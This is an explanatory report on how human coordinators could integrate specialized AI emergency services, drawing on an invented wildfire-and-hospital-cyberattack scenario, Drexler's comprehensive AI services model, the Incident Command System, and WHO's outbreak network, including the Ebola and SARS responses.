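# Human coordination of specialized AI responders, judged from incident command, outbreak networks and computer emergency teams

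## What has to be integrated when specialists respond

A large emergency, such as a wildfire, an epidemic or an attack on computer networks, needs several kinds of expert at once. These experts usually work for different organizations, so someone has to combine their work into a single response. Fire services, public health bodies and computer security teams have each built permanent structures for doing this. AI systems now do some of the specialist work, including spotting smoke on camera feeds and cutting infected computers off from a network, and they sometimes finish before a person has read the first alert. The coordinator also has to combine the output of these systems with the work of people.

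### A fire, a hospital and four AI services

Suppose a fire starts on a ridge above a town with one hospital, on the same afternoon that criminals break into the hospital's network. Four AI services respond, each belonging to a different organization. The power company's camera service detects the smoke and alerts the fire agency. A university's forecasting service projects that smoke will make the hospital unusable by 9 p.m. The regional health authority's supply service predicts burn injuries, finds that this hospital has the nearest surgical team, and sends it ambulances and forty units of blood of mixed types. Inside the hospital, a security service detects malicious code on a workstation and disconnects it from the network two minutes later. The blood laboratory uses that workstation for cross-matching, the test that shows whether a patient can safely receive a particular unit of blood.

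Each service has done its own task correctly, but ambulances are now bringing patients to a building that should be emptying, and much of the blood on its way there will be useless because doctors who cannot cross-match must use type O. Reconnecting the workstation would solve the blood problem but might let the attackers into the rest of the network, and none of the four services has the task of making that choice.

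The case is invented, but most of it has a real counterpart. *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI* (Pineda and Peterson, 2026) describes a March afternoon when an AI camera detected what looked like smoke in an Arizona national forest. Human analysts ruled out cloud and dust, then alerted the state's forest service and its largest electric utility, and crews stopped the fire before it grew past 7 acres. The utility had nearly 40 such cameras, and the state's fire agency had seven. The forecasting service has no working counterpart yet, but a group at George Mason University and its partners are building a system to predict where a fire will burn and which communities will get the worst smoke, which they hope to have working in three years.

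Commercial security software can already isolate computers automatically. Microsoft's published timeline of an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, shows that its software detected malicious activity on one computer at 09:23:20, selected isolation as the response at 09:25:02, and disconnected the machine from the network at 09:25:28. The process took 128 seconds, most of it spent correlating alerts, and involved no analyst. Microsoft keeps the threshold for such action at 99% precision, so about one isolation in a hundred affects a machine that was not compromised. The isolation expires after a set time, and staff can lift it sooner.

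A computer attack can also contribute to a blood shortage. In 2024 an attack on Synnovis, which runs laboratories for London hospitals, left several hospital trusts unable to cross-match blood, so they used type O instead. NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack* acknowledges that this contributed to a national shortage. By 25 July, national stocks of O negative had fallen to 1.6 days, and unfilled donor appointments had made the shortage worse, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *NHS calls national blood shortage amber alert* (2024). People planning for a network intrusion in London would not naturally have included the country's blood donors on their list of people to call.

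### The five functions of the integrating layer

The *integrating layer* is whoever joins the outputs of separate specialists into one response. In the hospital case, its first job would be to keep a common picture, one account of the situation that every responder works from. The supply service's data show an open hospital, the forecast shows a building full of smoke by nine, and the security log shows a network under attack. All three are true, but no one place holds them all. Cal OES (2022), California's emergency management office, puts "situation assessment" first among its coordination functions, ahead of ranking incidents and allocating scarce resources.

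The next functions here are also setting priorities and assigning resources. Somebody has to decide whether to treat the new casualties at the hospital or empty it first. That decision determines how to assign the ambulances, since an ambulance cannot bring one patient in while it takes another out. American agencies often give this work to a multiagency coordination group, made up of officials from the organizations that share the problem, and they do this well beyond firefighting. The Washington Invasive Species Council's (2024) guide for such groups also gives them the job of harmonizing agency policies.

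Much of the trouble lies in that last item. The hospital's security policy is to isolate any infected machine, and its clinical policy is to keep the blood laboratory running. Both are sensible, but on this afternoon the hospital cannot follow both. Settling conflicts, the fourth function, means deciding which policy gives way and for how long.

The fifth function is to authorize or stop action. Emergency managers in the United States distinguish command, the legal authority to direct people in the field, from coordination, which supports commanders with priorities, resources and information. A body can perform the first four functions well through coordination alone, but it needs authority for the fifth. California's fire cameras are a small-scale example. GovTech reports that in one year they detected 1,668 of the 7,553 wildfires in the state fire agency's jurisdiction, 636 of them before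 anyone had called 911. The cameras send a message to a dispatch center, and engines leave the station only after a person there verifies it.

Better detection does little to reduce this work. Patrick Roberts, a RAND researcher who has studied wildfire technology, told Pineda and Peterson that after an accurate alert, someone still has to decide whether to send help, where to send it and whether to consider evacuation.

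### Drexler's services model

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) contains the best-developed theory of AI as a collection of services. Drexler proposed looking at what AI developers actually build, which is systems that perform tasks for someone. He was arguing against the assumption that very capable AI would be a single agent that plans and acts on the world in pursuit of its own goals. He called his model comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. It is comprehensive because one of the services is developing new services, so the collection can grow to cover any task people want done.

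A service is bounded when its task is limited, however broad its knowledge. Drexler's talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), which preceded the report, defines a service as something that does roughly what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources." Machine translation is the standard example, since the job ends once the text has been translated. A translation system might draw on vast knowledge of chemistry and human motives to do this well and still be bounded.

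Optimization means tuning a system to score well on some measure. Drexler also argues that the measure determines whether stronger optimization makes the system more dangerous, as people often assume it does. If the objective is limited in space, time and scope, and if developers also lower the score for computing use and unwanted side effects, then stronger optimization removes whatever the task does not need, just as designing a car for racing removes room for passengers.

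The hospital case shows the drawback of this boundedness. A service that isn't rewarded for effects beyond its task has no incentive to pursue them, which makes it safer. But it also has no incentive to take them into account unless someone has included them in its objective, so somebody else has to handle the effects of one service on another. An isolation service whose developers never thought about blood, for example, will treat the laboratory's workstation like any other. Drexler predicts that unintended and perverse interactions among some sets of services "will likely be a routine occurrence."

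Agents are optional in this model because the services can supply them like any other product. If a collection of services can already do any task and build better services, it provides what people usually want from a general-purpose agent, including self-improvement, so a single agent with the same abilities adds little. Drexler still allows for agents. In the 2018 talk, a self-driving car counts as an agent because it plans and acts. By that loose test, the software that isolated QNET's computer is also a small agent, and like the car, it has a task that ends.

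In his report, Drexler treats joining services together as a job in its own right. Running a chemical plant takes chemists, engineers and accountants, and managing across their tasks has only limited overlap with what any of them knows. He allows that software can do this managing, since some services coordinate other services. He cites a 2017 translation system in which one component sends fragments of a sentence to a few small "expert" networks out of thousands. In a later essay on what he calls open agencies, where separate systems propose plans, criticize them and carry them out, Drexler says the scheme describes roles and relationships, "not the systems that fill those roles." A large model could fill any or all of the roles.

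Drexler expects people to keep the strategic choices, but that is a forecast about what decision-makers will want, and the CAIS architecture would work even if they didn't. Readers have sometimes thought the model implies more than it does. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), for example, groups CAIS with systems that stay "embedded in human control loops" and contrasts them with integrated agents that take over more of the control.

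The technology has also developed differently from what the 2019 report pictured. Since large language models arrived, Drexler has conceded that the report imagined specialized systems behind specialized services, whereas one general model turned out to provide many of them (*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* makes the same criticism). Drexler also now thinks general agents are easier to build than the report assumed, and likely to appear. In an emergency, the forecaster and the supply planner could therefore be the same model with different instructions, and might well make the same mistakes despite having separate jobs.

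### Three possible integrators

At five o'clock, someone or something has to decide whether to reconnect the blood laboratory's workstation to the network. There are three broad options for who or what decides, and they differ mainly in when they involve human judgment.

People could make this decision on the spot. A duty officer would call the laboratory and the hospital's security lead, check the smoke forecast, and perhaps decide to leave the machine isolated and turn the ambulances around. This would take some minutes even if everyone answered the phone. The officer would also have to learn in time that the isolated machine is the one that matches blood.

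A *machine orchestrator*, an AI system that assigns tasks to other AI systems and combines their results, could use all four outputs to revise the plan within seconds. It might send the casualties to the next hospital and redirect the blood with them. People would then exercise judgment mostly through the orchestrator's design and instructions, which would have to cover, for instance, how much risk to the network a transfusion justifies. Drexler observes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that orchestration of this general kind has become central to how developers build AI systems, though in the approach the essay describes, people choose among the plans.

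Alternatively, the hospital's managers could have agreed on a rule for the laboratory's machines months before the fire, and the security service would apply it. An action that people authorize in advance for stated conditions is a *preapproved action*. Microsoft offers a simple version of such a rule, which lets an administrator exempt chosen machines from automated responses altogether. The company advises against using it because each exemption leaves a gap in the defense. With a preapproved action, people can weigh the decision without time pressure and with the right experts present, but without knowing that the break-in will come on the day of a fire.

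Existing systems already combine people, software and preset rules. In the QNET case, people had set the conditions for isolation beforehand, software assessed whether the attack met them, and staff could undo the isolation. The five functions can also be divided among them. Software might maintain the common picture while a person sets priorities and a standing rule settles the most common conflicts. Asking who or what should perform each function is therefore more useful than looking for a single owner of the whole job.

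### Three human structures as a comparison

People have long coordinated specialists they do not employ, and much of that experience comes from three structures. The Incident Command System (ICS), first developed for California wildfires, puts crews from many agencies under one command for the duration of an emergency. The World Health Organization uses the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) to arrange for experts from partner institutions to help countries that need support with an epidemic. Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) handle attacks and software flaws, and a national team coordinates responses across a country's companies and agencies, most of which do not have to follow its instructions.

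These human systems are relevant because they coordinate responders who have no common employer. The hospital's four services belong to a power company, a university, a health authority and a software supplier's customer, and no single manager can order all of them to change course. Arizona's cameras already serve a utility and a fire agency whose interests overlap but are not identical. Drexler also uses human institutions, with their delegation, budgets and review, as a model for organizing AI. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, presents the *Framework* essay as a call to think about the institutions that would direct machine intelligence.

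The comparison is weakest where it depends on the specialists being people. Human experts report at a pace other people can follow. ICS limits the span of control, the number of people or units one supervisor directs, and any such limit rests on an assumption about how quickly those units produce news and requests. When an isolation takes 128 seconds from first alert to finish, people have little time to discuss it.

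A human crew leader can also turn down an assignment that seems too dangerous, and the commander learns from the refusal that something on the ridge differs from the map. Some AI models decline requests as well, but a model that has only the map to go on cannot correct it. Human experts also draw on knowledge outside their job description, so a technician sent to unplug the laboratory's workstation would probably have asked what it was for.

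In other respects, AI services are easier to coordinate than people. A commander can ask ten models for ten evacuation plans and discard nine, but human planners would not tolerate this for long. The record of the three structures is therefore good evidence about what integration involves and how it fails between organizations, but weaker evidence about how much of it a person can do at the speed AI services work.

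As more of the specialists become AI services that work faster than people, human coordinators may not be able to keep all five integrating functions. Whether they can, and which functions they should keep if they cannot, depends on how quickly decisions must be made, how many outputs a coordinator can absorb, and whether the coordinator's judgment still improves the response.

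## How the Incident Command System joins many agencies under one plan

The Incident Command System (ICS) comes close to assigning all five integrating functions to one position, the incident commander. American fire agencies designed the system after a disaster in which they were willing to help each other but had no good way to combine their crews.

### From the 1970 fires to a national system

Over 13 days in 1970, wildfires in California killed 16 people, destroyed 700 structures and burned more than half a million acres. According to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, the agencies cooperated as well as they could, but problems with communication and coordination hampered them. In 1971 Congress approved money for the U.S. Forest Service to design a solution. A year later California's forestry department, the governor's emergency office and four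 local fire departments joined the project, which took the name FIRESCOPE (Firefighting Resources of California Organized for Potential Emergencies).

The U.S. Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)* lists what had been going wrong. Too many people reported to one supervisor. Agencies arrived with different structures, different terms and incompatible radios, and they hardly planned together. Nobody could be sure who had authority over whom. The Forest Service called unclear objectives "probably the worst problem." An agency could therefore perform well by its own standards and still work against another, as the four AI services did at the hospital.

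StatPearls, a medical reference work, also describes what responders call freelancing, when crews or specialists dispatch themselves or start work without coordinating with anyone. Freelancing causes confusion, and it is dangerous because a commander who does not know that a crew is on a slope cannot warn it when the wind changes. The supply service in the hospital case was freelancing when it sent ambulances and blood based on its own prediction.

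The designers settled early on four requirements. The system had to suit incidents of any kind and size, and it had to be cheap enough to run. Agencies had to be able to use it for routine calls as well as disasters, so that responders would already know it when a disaster came. It also had to be standard enough for people from distant agencies to form one organization quickly. The agencies agreed on common terms and procedures in 1976, used parts of the system on several wildfires in 1978, and were using it widely across Southern California by 1981. FIRESCOPE also produced a companion system for dividing scarce crews among several fires at once, and the multiagency coordination groups described earlier do the same kind of work.

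ICS, which firefighters designed for themselves, then spread through federal policy to police forces, hospitals and public health departments. In 2003 President George W. Bush ordered a single national approach to emergencies, which became the National Incident Management System (NIMS). NIMS uses ICS as its structure for running the scene. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) published the first NIMS document in 2004, and FEMA's *Course Introduction* lists 2017 as the year of the latest revision. Agencies that want federal help with disaster preparedness have to comply with NIMS. Federal departments have to use it too, and the Department of the Interior's *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01* cites both a statute and the 2003 order as the reason.

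### A commander and four sections

The first qualified officer to reach a small fire takes command and at first handles every function. FEMA's *Resources for Senior Officials* (2019), a handbook for elected officials and agency heads, states the underlying principle that supervisors keep every function they have not delegated. As the fire grows, the commander hands functions to other people, and the organization adds only the positions it needs.

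On a large incident, four sections carry out most of the response. Operations directs the crews and equipment and has most of the people at the incident. Planning tracks the fire and everyone assigned to it, makes maps and predictions, and drafts the plan. Logistics provides food, transport, radios and medical care for the responders. Finance and administration records hours, contracts and claims, though not every incident needs it. Command is the fifth standard function, and FEMA allows for a sixth, intelligence and investigations, when someone has to find the cause of an emergency such as a disease outbreak or a cyberattack. The break-in at the hospital would therefore fit within the structure.

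In larger incidents, the commander no longer directs crews but, in FEMA's words, "manages the organization and not the incident." The commander sets objectives and priorities, approves the plan and requests for resources, and makes sure the section chiefs are working toward the same result.

Three officers outside the sections report to the commander. One handles public information. The liaison officer works with the assisting agencies and watches for trouble between them. The safety officer looks for hazards and has emergency authority to stop an unsafe act without the operations chief's agreement. People working to control a fire sometimes accept risks they shouldn't, so ICS gives the power to halt work to someone with a different job.

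Everybody in the organization has exactly one supervisor. This rule, called unity of command, prevents a crew from receiving one order from its home department and a conflicting one from a supervisor at the incident. The rule applies only to orders, so section chiefs may exchange information with anyone. The planning chief could ask a technician in the blood laboratory what the isolated workstation was for, but could not tell the technician to reconnect it.

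Standard terms let strangers work together within this structure. People use plain English on the radio instead of their department's numeric codes, and they take a standard title during the incident, whatever their usual rank. Resources have standard names too. A strike team is a set number of units of the same kind, such as fire engines, while a task force combines different kinds for one mission. Agencies also sort major resources into types, so a commander who requests one from another county knows roughly what will arrive.

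Crews and equipment are supposed to travel only when the proper authority requests them, and to check in on arrival. Under these rules, the forty units of blood would have stayed in storage until someone asked for them. The requester would have had to specify a blood type, and might then have called the laboratory and learned that it could no longer cross-match.

### When several agencies share command

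A senior official, such as a mayor or the head of a land agency, delegates authority to the incident commander, usually in a letter that sets out priorities and limits, and then stays out of the tactics. This is simple when one jurisdiction is clearly responsible, but many emergencies cross a boundary or need an agency with legal powers that the commander lacks.

For these cases ICS has *unified command*, in which representatives of the responsible agencies do the commander's job together. FEMA states that unified command has no single commander. The representatives approve one set of objectives and allocate resources regardless of which agency owns them, while each agency keeps its own authority and accountability. The same sections work under all the representatives, so the crews still receive one plan.

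A good objective can settle several conflicts that would be hard to settle one at a time. At the hospital, the fire agency, the health authority and the hospital itself might form a unified command and agree to empty the building by 8 p.m., an hour before the smoke was due. The ambulances would then start taking patients out. The conflict between the security and clinical policies would also shrink, because the laboratory would have to match blood for only a few more hours and for fewer patients each hour.

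Unified command depends on having people present who can decide for their agencies. FEMA requires an assisting agency's representative to have this authority over the agency's part in the response, because someone who must call headquarters about every question delays decisions without being able to make them. Since the partners must approve objectives jointly, any one of them can hold up an objective by refusing to agree. Agencies accept this because they would otherwise have several commanders working from different plans.

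The five integrating functions fall within ICS as follows.

| Integrating function | Where ICS places it |
|---|---|
| Keeping a common picture | The planning section, helped by standard terms, check-in and a shared communications plan |
| Setting priorities | The incident commander or unified command, within the senior official's delegation |
| Assigning resources | Operations for crews at the scene, logistics for obtaining more, with the commander approving requests |
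| Settling conflicts | The nearest supervisor whom both parties share, or the partners in unified command when agencies disagree |
| Authorizing or stopping action | The commander, who approves the plan, and the safety officer, who can halt unsafe work |

The commander does only part of this work personally. ICS gives the commander alone the authority to settle disagreements between sections, and other people sort most of the information before it reaches the commander.

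### The action plan and its clock

The sections coordinate through the *incident action plan*, which covers a fixed stretch of time called the operational period, often 12 hours. According to StatPearls, every plan must state what the responders want to do, who is responsible, how they will communicate, and what happens if someone is hurt. Plans for small incidents are usually spoken. FEMA advises putting the plan in writing once an incident is likely to outlast one period, grows more complex or involves several agencies.

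While one shift works, the staff prepares the plan for the next. The commander sets or revises the objectives. The operations chief works out tactics to meet them and compares the crews and equipment needed with what the planning section lists as available. Logistics tries to obtain whatever is missing, and the safety officer checks the tactics for hazards. The chiefs then review the draft at a planning meeting, where they often find conflicts, such as two sections counting on the same helicopter. The commander approves the plan, the supervisors hear it at a briefing, and the new shift carries it out. The staff records results against the objectives, and planning for the next period starts from that record.

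A 12-hour cycle is slow compared with the AI services in the hospital case. Microsoft's software took 128 seconds to isolate a computer at QNET, so it could do that more than 300 times in succession within one operational period. Under ICS, the plan sets the crews' objectives and who works where, but supervisors decide how to carry out their own assignments, and the operations chief can make or approve urgent changes without waiting for the next plan.

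Planning is harder at the beginning of an emergency. FEMA acknowledges that responders do not always produce a formal plan for the first operational period of an incident that came without warning. The hospital's fire starts in the afternoon and the smoke arrives at nine, so the most important choices would come before the first written plan. *Integrating Disaster Response Tools for Clinical Leadership* calls ICS indispensable but warns that it can be restrictive in this initial phase, and links the problem to the system's reliance on checklists.

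Long incidents also continue after the people running them leave, so ICS has a procedure for transferring command. The outgoing commander briefs the incoming one on whatever is essential for continuing safely, and everyone on the incident is told that command has changed. The National Wildfire Coordinating Group, which coordinates fire management across federal and state agencies, gives more detail in *Incident Commander Complex*, its job description for commanders of the most demanding fires. An arriving team receives a briefing and shadows the team it is replacing. Its commander then establishes a common operating picture with the section chiefs, and afterward reviews the delegation of authority and the objectives every day. Deputies must be as qualified as the people they stand in for. As a result, several people can fill the integrating role in turn, and successors can find much of what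 they need to know in documents.

### How many supervisors a response needs

Span of control determines how large this organization has to be. If a fire has 125 crews and each supervisor directs five subordinates, the crews need 25 supervisors. Those 25 need five supervisors, and those five need one. The total is 31 supervisors in three layers, about one for every four crews.

In a full pyramid where each supervisor directs *s* units, *N* crews need (*N* − 1) ÷ (*s* − 1) supervisors. With a span of five, each added supervisor takes charge of five undirected units but is initially undirected too, so the number of undirected units falls by four. Going from 125 undirected crews to a single undirected supervisor at the top therefore takes 124 ÷ 4 = 31 supervisors.

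In ICS terms, the 31 might be 25 leaders of strike teams or task forces, five division supervisors who each run a stretch of the fire, and the operations chief. That count excludes the incident commander and the planning, logistics and finance staff. With a full staff, the commander directly supervises four section chiefs and three officers, which is more than five people.

The number of supervisors depends heavily on how many subordinates each can handle. With seven each, 125 crews would need 18 + 3 + 1 = 22 supervisors, still in three layers. With three each, they would need 42 + 14 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 64, in five layers. Growth in the number of crews is easier to absorb. With five subordinates per supervisor, five times as many crews (625) would need 156 supervisors but only one more layer.

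Each layer slows communication, since a crew's report passes through its leader, the division supervisor and the operations chief before it reaches the commander, and any of them may shorten, delay or omit it. But the layers are also meant to filter reports. If each crew reports every half hour, a leader with five crews hears from one every six minutes, which is manageable, while a commander listening to all 125 crews would receive a report about every 14 seconds.

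Official guidance on how many people one supervisor should manage has loosened over time. Older teaching gave a range of three to seven, and StatPearls still does, advising anyone with more than seven subordinates to delegate. FEMA now calls one supervisor to five subordinates optimal, but its *NIMS Management Characteristic* describes the ratio as "only a guideline" and notes that effective management often requires a different one. A diagram in *NIMS Management*, another of FEMA's course pages, still shows the older range beside text that gives the newer ratio.

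FEMA says the right span of control depends on the type of incident, the task, the hazards, the distances involved, the experience of the people and how easily they can communicate. Several of these factors would change if some of the subordinates were AI services, so the figure of five should not be applied to them without new evidence. When a span becomes unmanageable, FEMA recommends adding supervisors in between or moving subordinates to another supervisor.

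### What researchers have found

After half a century of use, there is surprisingly little proof that ICS improves results. StatPearls treats the system as the national standard but says evidence that it improves outcomes is lacking. Part of the reason must be practical, since nobody can run the same wildfire with and without ICS. Most of the research examines the narrower question of when the system works as its designers intended.

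The most favorable assessment of ICS comes from organizational researchers who studied one fire department's use of it and found that it produced remarkably flexible and reliable temporary organizations. ICS is plainly bureaucratic, so this finding is at odds with a common view in organization theory that bureaucracy, with its fixed roles and chains of approval, is efficient in stable conditions and clumsy in volatile ones. The researchers traced this performance to three main factors. Officers could reshape the structure during the incident by adding positions, moving people between roles, letting the person with the relevant expertise lead, or abandoning a failing approach and starting over. The department also supported improvisation within limits, and its officers worked to maintain a shared understanding of the situation.

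This finding matters because a chart of ICS makes it look far more rigid than it is when skilled responders use it. But the evidence comes from a single department, whose members trained together and used the system regularly. It is good evidence that a strict hierarchy can adapt quickly, but not that the hierarchy alone is responsible, since people who know each other that well might coordinate tolerably well under many arrangements.

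Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, studied ICS in a much less favorable setting: nine disasters to which FEMA had sent urban search and rescue task forces, which look for people in collapsed buildings. Its effectiveness varied with the incident and the organizations using it. ICS worked best when its users already formed a community, when the demands on them were routine, and when there was little "emergence," the sociologists' term for the new groups and improvised ways of working that appear after a disaster, such as neighbors who start digging before any agency arrives.

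Buck and colleagues concluded that ICS is a partial solution that coordinates separate organizations and imposes order on certain parts of a chaotic scene. They also predicted that the federal effort to make it the comprehensive principle of disaster management, including recovery and reconstruction, would probably not succeed as intended. Their nine cases were all serious enough to bring in federal teams, so they provide little evidence about the ordinary fires and road accidents for which agencies use ICS most often.

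The agencies in an ICS chart remain separate organizations with their own budgets, legal duties and bosses. Moynihan (2008), in *The Network Governance of Crisis Response*, compared ICS responses to several crises, including Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and found that this underlying network fundamentally affects how the hierarchy operates. More members make coordination harder, agencies may dispute who holds authority, and commanders often have to rely on trust where they lack formal control. During Katrina, National Guard troops in Louisiana answered to the governor while active-duty troops answered to a federal general. Merging these two chains of command would have required the agreement of the officials at the top of each.

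A 2016 methodological review by Jensen and Thompson found that research on ICS was scant, though growing, and judged that it suggests the system "may be limited in its usefulness." *A literature review and analysis of the incident command system* (2016) gives three reasons why evaluations differ so much: researchers disagree about what kind of system ICS is, they study disasters of very different sizes, and the agencies they study implement it differently. A department that uses ICS every day and one that learned it from an online course to qualify for a grant may both report that they use it, so a poor result in the second is weak evidence about the system's design.

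The main criticism from this research is that ICS works for fire services but does not work for loose groups of strangers. The evidence supports much of this criticism. ICS was supposed to let people from distant agencies form one organization quickly, but the findings of Buck and colleagues suggest that they do so reliably only when they already have much in common. Volunteers, private companies and hospital technicians often don't. They may not know ICS terms, and nobody at the incident can order them to follow the plan.

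Still, the critics have mostly identified the conditions ICS needs, and agencies can create some of these in advance. FEMA recommends using the system for every incident, however small, because regular use maintains the skills. A hospital that joins the fire service's exercises is also more familiar to firefighters when a real fire occurs. In *The Missing Piece of NIMS*, Renaud (2012) reports that many practitioners find the system severely limited in the field, but she considers it rash to discard something so useful for structuring a response. She would teach commanders to function in the disorder that comes before the structure is in place.

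AI services meet some of the conditions for ICS more easily than others. Giving them a common vocabulary is far easier than retraining a thousand volunteers, and a service that waits for a request is easy to build. Trust is harder to establish. A commander learns which division supervisor exaggerates by working with that person through several fires. An AI service that its developer updated last month may have no comparable record, even if the commander used a service with the same name last summer.

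### Where AI tools fit in the structure

The AI cameras that watch for wildfires in California and Arizona do their main work before an incident has a commander. They add the first item to the common picture, the location of smoke. A person then checks the alert, which fits the ICS rule that resources move only on an authorized request, because even an accurate alert is not such a request.

Forecasting tools would fit within the ICS planning section, which is already responsible for periodic predictions and can call on technical specialists such as meteorologists and fire behavior specialists. NWCG also lists considering the effects of smoke on sensitive areas among a complex incident commander's duties. The smoke forecasting system that the George Mason group is building would, if it works, help with that duty by improving the agencies' shared picture of the incident and informing priorities.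 The commander would still decide whether the hospital or the town's main road out came first.

A language model could also help with paperwork by drafting the incident status summary, a standard form that the commander must check is current and accurate, or by assembling the first version of an action plan from the sections' contributions. The people who now hold the five functions would keep them, as long as the commander actually reads the draft. Proposals for machine orchestrators go further by having software make the assignments.

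Security software that disconnects computers automatically is harder to fit into ICS. ICS treats a crew or a piece of equipment as a resource with an identified supervisor, who checks it in and is responsible for it. The hospital's isolation service has an owner, but it was running before the incident began and follows a standing policy that perhaps nobody at the command post has read. To include it in ICS, someone from the hospital's security staff would have to check it in like any other resource and tell the planning section which machines it is allowed to disconnect.

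## How the WHO outbreak network supplies experts on request

An incident commander can direct another agency's crews because that agency has accepted ICS and sent them to work under an ICS plan. Countries have no equivalent arrangement for epidemics. The World Health Organization (WHO) can advise a health ministry, but it cannot take over a country's response or make a foreign university or laboratory send staff. GOARN, WHO's network for supplying outbreak experts, works within those limits, and the host government stays in charge.

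### A network without a commander

GOARN was created to address a problem that California's fire chiefs had also faced. Institutions were sending teams to epidemics without coordinating them, and none could cover every part of a response alone, according to WHO's *GOARN marks 25 years of advancing global health emergency preparedness and response* (2025). The network came out of a meeting in Geneva on 26–28 April 2000, where WHO brought together 121 representatives of 67 institutions.

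GOARN's permanent structure is small. A steering committee of 21 partner institutions approves the work plan and admits new members. An operational support team, in Geneva and WHO's regional offices, runs the network from day to day and coordinates missions. GOARN offers its support only "when requested."

By April 2025 the network had sent more than 3,645 international responders to over 175 emergencies in 114 countries. That averages about 21 people per emergency, far fewer than a large epidemic needs. WHO describes a deliberate shift from sending large numbers of foreigners in every field to filling specific gaps. GOARN therefore mainly supplies scarce skills, and local people do most of the work.

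GOARN membership is voluntary and open to institutions below the national level, so US states and cities could join even after the United States completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026. California announced the next day that it would join, and Illinois, New York City and New York State followed by 10 February (Cullinan, 2026, *WHO Welcomes US States to its Global Disease Outbreaks Network*). A WHO official put the membership at over 360 that month, up from about 310 the previous spring.

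Members meet weekly and exchange outbreak reports, so the American newcomers gain early information as well as a way to send people abroad. They probably cannot replace what the federal government used to contribute. Ray Arthur, a former chair of the steering committee, had directed the global disease detection center at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and state health departments rarely have anyone in that kind of job.

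### One deployment, from signal to fieldwork

In spring 2026 an outbreak of Ebola disease began in Ituri, a conflict-ridden province in the northeast of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a species with only two earlier recorded outbreaks. Britain's contribution shows how a GOARN deployment works.

The process starts with a signal, such as a laboratory result, a news story or a cluster of unexplained deaths. In Mongbwalu, a mining area, four health workers at one hospital died within four days. Signals like this must be verified before anyone sends a team. Under the International Health Regulations, the legal framework for cross-border health threats, WHO asks a designated office in the country concerned to verify an unofficial report, and the office has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply. In this case, laboratory tests confirmed the virus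 in eight samples, and the DRC's health ministry declared an outbreak on 15 May (WHO, 2026). WHO's director-general declared an international emergency a day later.

Outside institutions then had to wait for a request. One of these is the UK Public Health Rapid Support Team, a standing group of outbreak specialists. A British government statement from May, reprinted in UKPOL's *UK steps up support to stop spread of Ebola in eastern DRC* (2026), said the team was ready to go if the DRC, Uganda, WHO or another partner in the response asked for it. WHO and its partners began their own work without waiting for GOARN. WHO delivered 11.5 tonnes of supplies within 72 hours of the declaration, and more than 35 experts and first responders from WHO and the ministry went to the affected area (WHO, 2026).

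Partner institutions answer requests to GOARN by offering experts through an online system, the GOARN Knowledge Platform. Besides technical skill, candidates must have relevant international experience and the right languages, which rules out many good doctors (Adachi and Murano, 2025, *Strengthening international response capacity*). Adachi and Murano's hospital in Tokyo joined GOARN in 2020 and found that Japanese clinicians often felt unprepared to volunteer. In 2022 it started a three-year fellowship to train them. A hospital may need years to prepare someone to answer a request that the network can circulate in minutes. At the time of writing, one fellow had worked in Nepal and Kenya and a second had begun training.

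On 16 June, a month after the declaration, the British government announced that it was sending help in response to formal requests through GOARN. UKHSA's *UK Public Health Rapid Support Team deploys* lists seven specialists. Four went to the eastern DRC to work on infection control, epidemiology and communication with communities, one went to WHO's office in Kinshasa, and one went to the neighboring Republic of Congo. The seventh, a data modeler, worked remotely.

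The four in the east joined WHO's field operations, which supported a response led by the Congolese government. The ministry had activated an incident management system that borrows heavily from ICS, and provincial officials met daily with all the partners. A visiting epidemiologist could recommend that a team go to a particular village but could not order it to go.

GOARN therefore does only part of the integrating layer's work. It helps assign resources by matching experts to requests, and its members' weekly exchange contributes to a common picture. The host government has to set priorities, settle conflicts and authorize action. If the AI services in the hospital case had worked this way, the supply service would have offered ambulances and blood, and the hospital's managers could have declined the ambulances and asked for type O. This would have avoided the worst of the confusion if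 someone at the hospital had time to read the offers.

### Gulu, SARS and West Africa

GOARN's first big test came in October 2000, six months after the Geneva meeting, when Ebola broke out around Gulu in northern Uganda. Foreign experts joined a response led by the Ugandan health ministry. The outbreak ended early in 2001 after 425 cases and 224 deaths.

Mike Ryan, one of the first responders sent there, later led WHO's emergencies program. He returned to Uganda in 2025 for another Ebola outbreak and praised how strong the ministry's own capacity had become. Praise is expected in an anniversary statement, but events in 2026 give his some support. Uganda recorded 20 confirmed cases of Bundibugyo disease, most of them after infected travelers arrived from the DRC, and brought the outbreak under control by late August. The comparison with the DRC is rather unfair because Uganda did not have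 to respond amid the war in Ituri, but it does suggest that visiting experts achieve more where a competent national organization can use them.

The response to the 2003 epidemic of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is a better example of specialists combining their results without a commander. Nobody knew the cause when the disease began to spread internationally. On 17 March WHO linked 11 laboratories in nine countries. Although such laboratories normally compete to publish first, these agreed to exchange samples and to share findings in daily conference calls and on a secure website.

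The early results conflicted. Some groups found signs of a paramyxovirus, from the family that includes measles, while others isolated an unfamiliar coronavirus. Since every group could see the others' data, each could test its own patients for both viruses, and evidence for the coronavirus soon accumulated. On 16 April, 30 days after setting up the network, WHO announced that a new coronavirus was the cause.

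WHO convened the laboratories and maintained their shared picture of the situation. It did not need authority over them, because more testing could settle a disagreement about which virus caused SARS. More data would also help with the conflict over the hospital's workstation, but someone would still have to decide how much risk to the network was acceptable for the sake of the patients.

The same epidemic showed the limits of working by invitation. SARS emerged in China's Guangdong province in November 2002. A team of international experts reached Beijing in late February 2003 but did not get permission to visit Guangdong until the start of April. SARS infected about 8,100 people and killed 774.

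The response to the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 is the most serious failure in this record. Guinea confirmed the disease in March, but WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August. More than 28,600 people fell ill and over 11,300 died. The independent Ebola Interim Assessment Panel found in July 2015 that the response had come too late. It could not fully explain why warnings in May and June had not led to adequate action, but it criticized WHO's reluctance to challenge governments. It also pointed to the lack of dedicated emergency funds and to countries' fear of losing trade and travel if they reported an outbreak openly.

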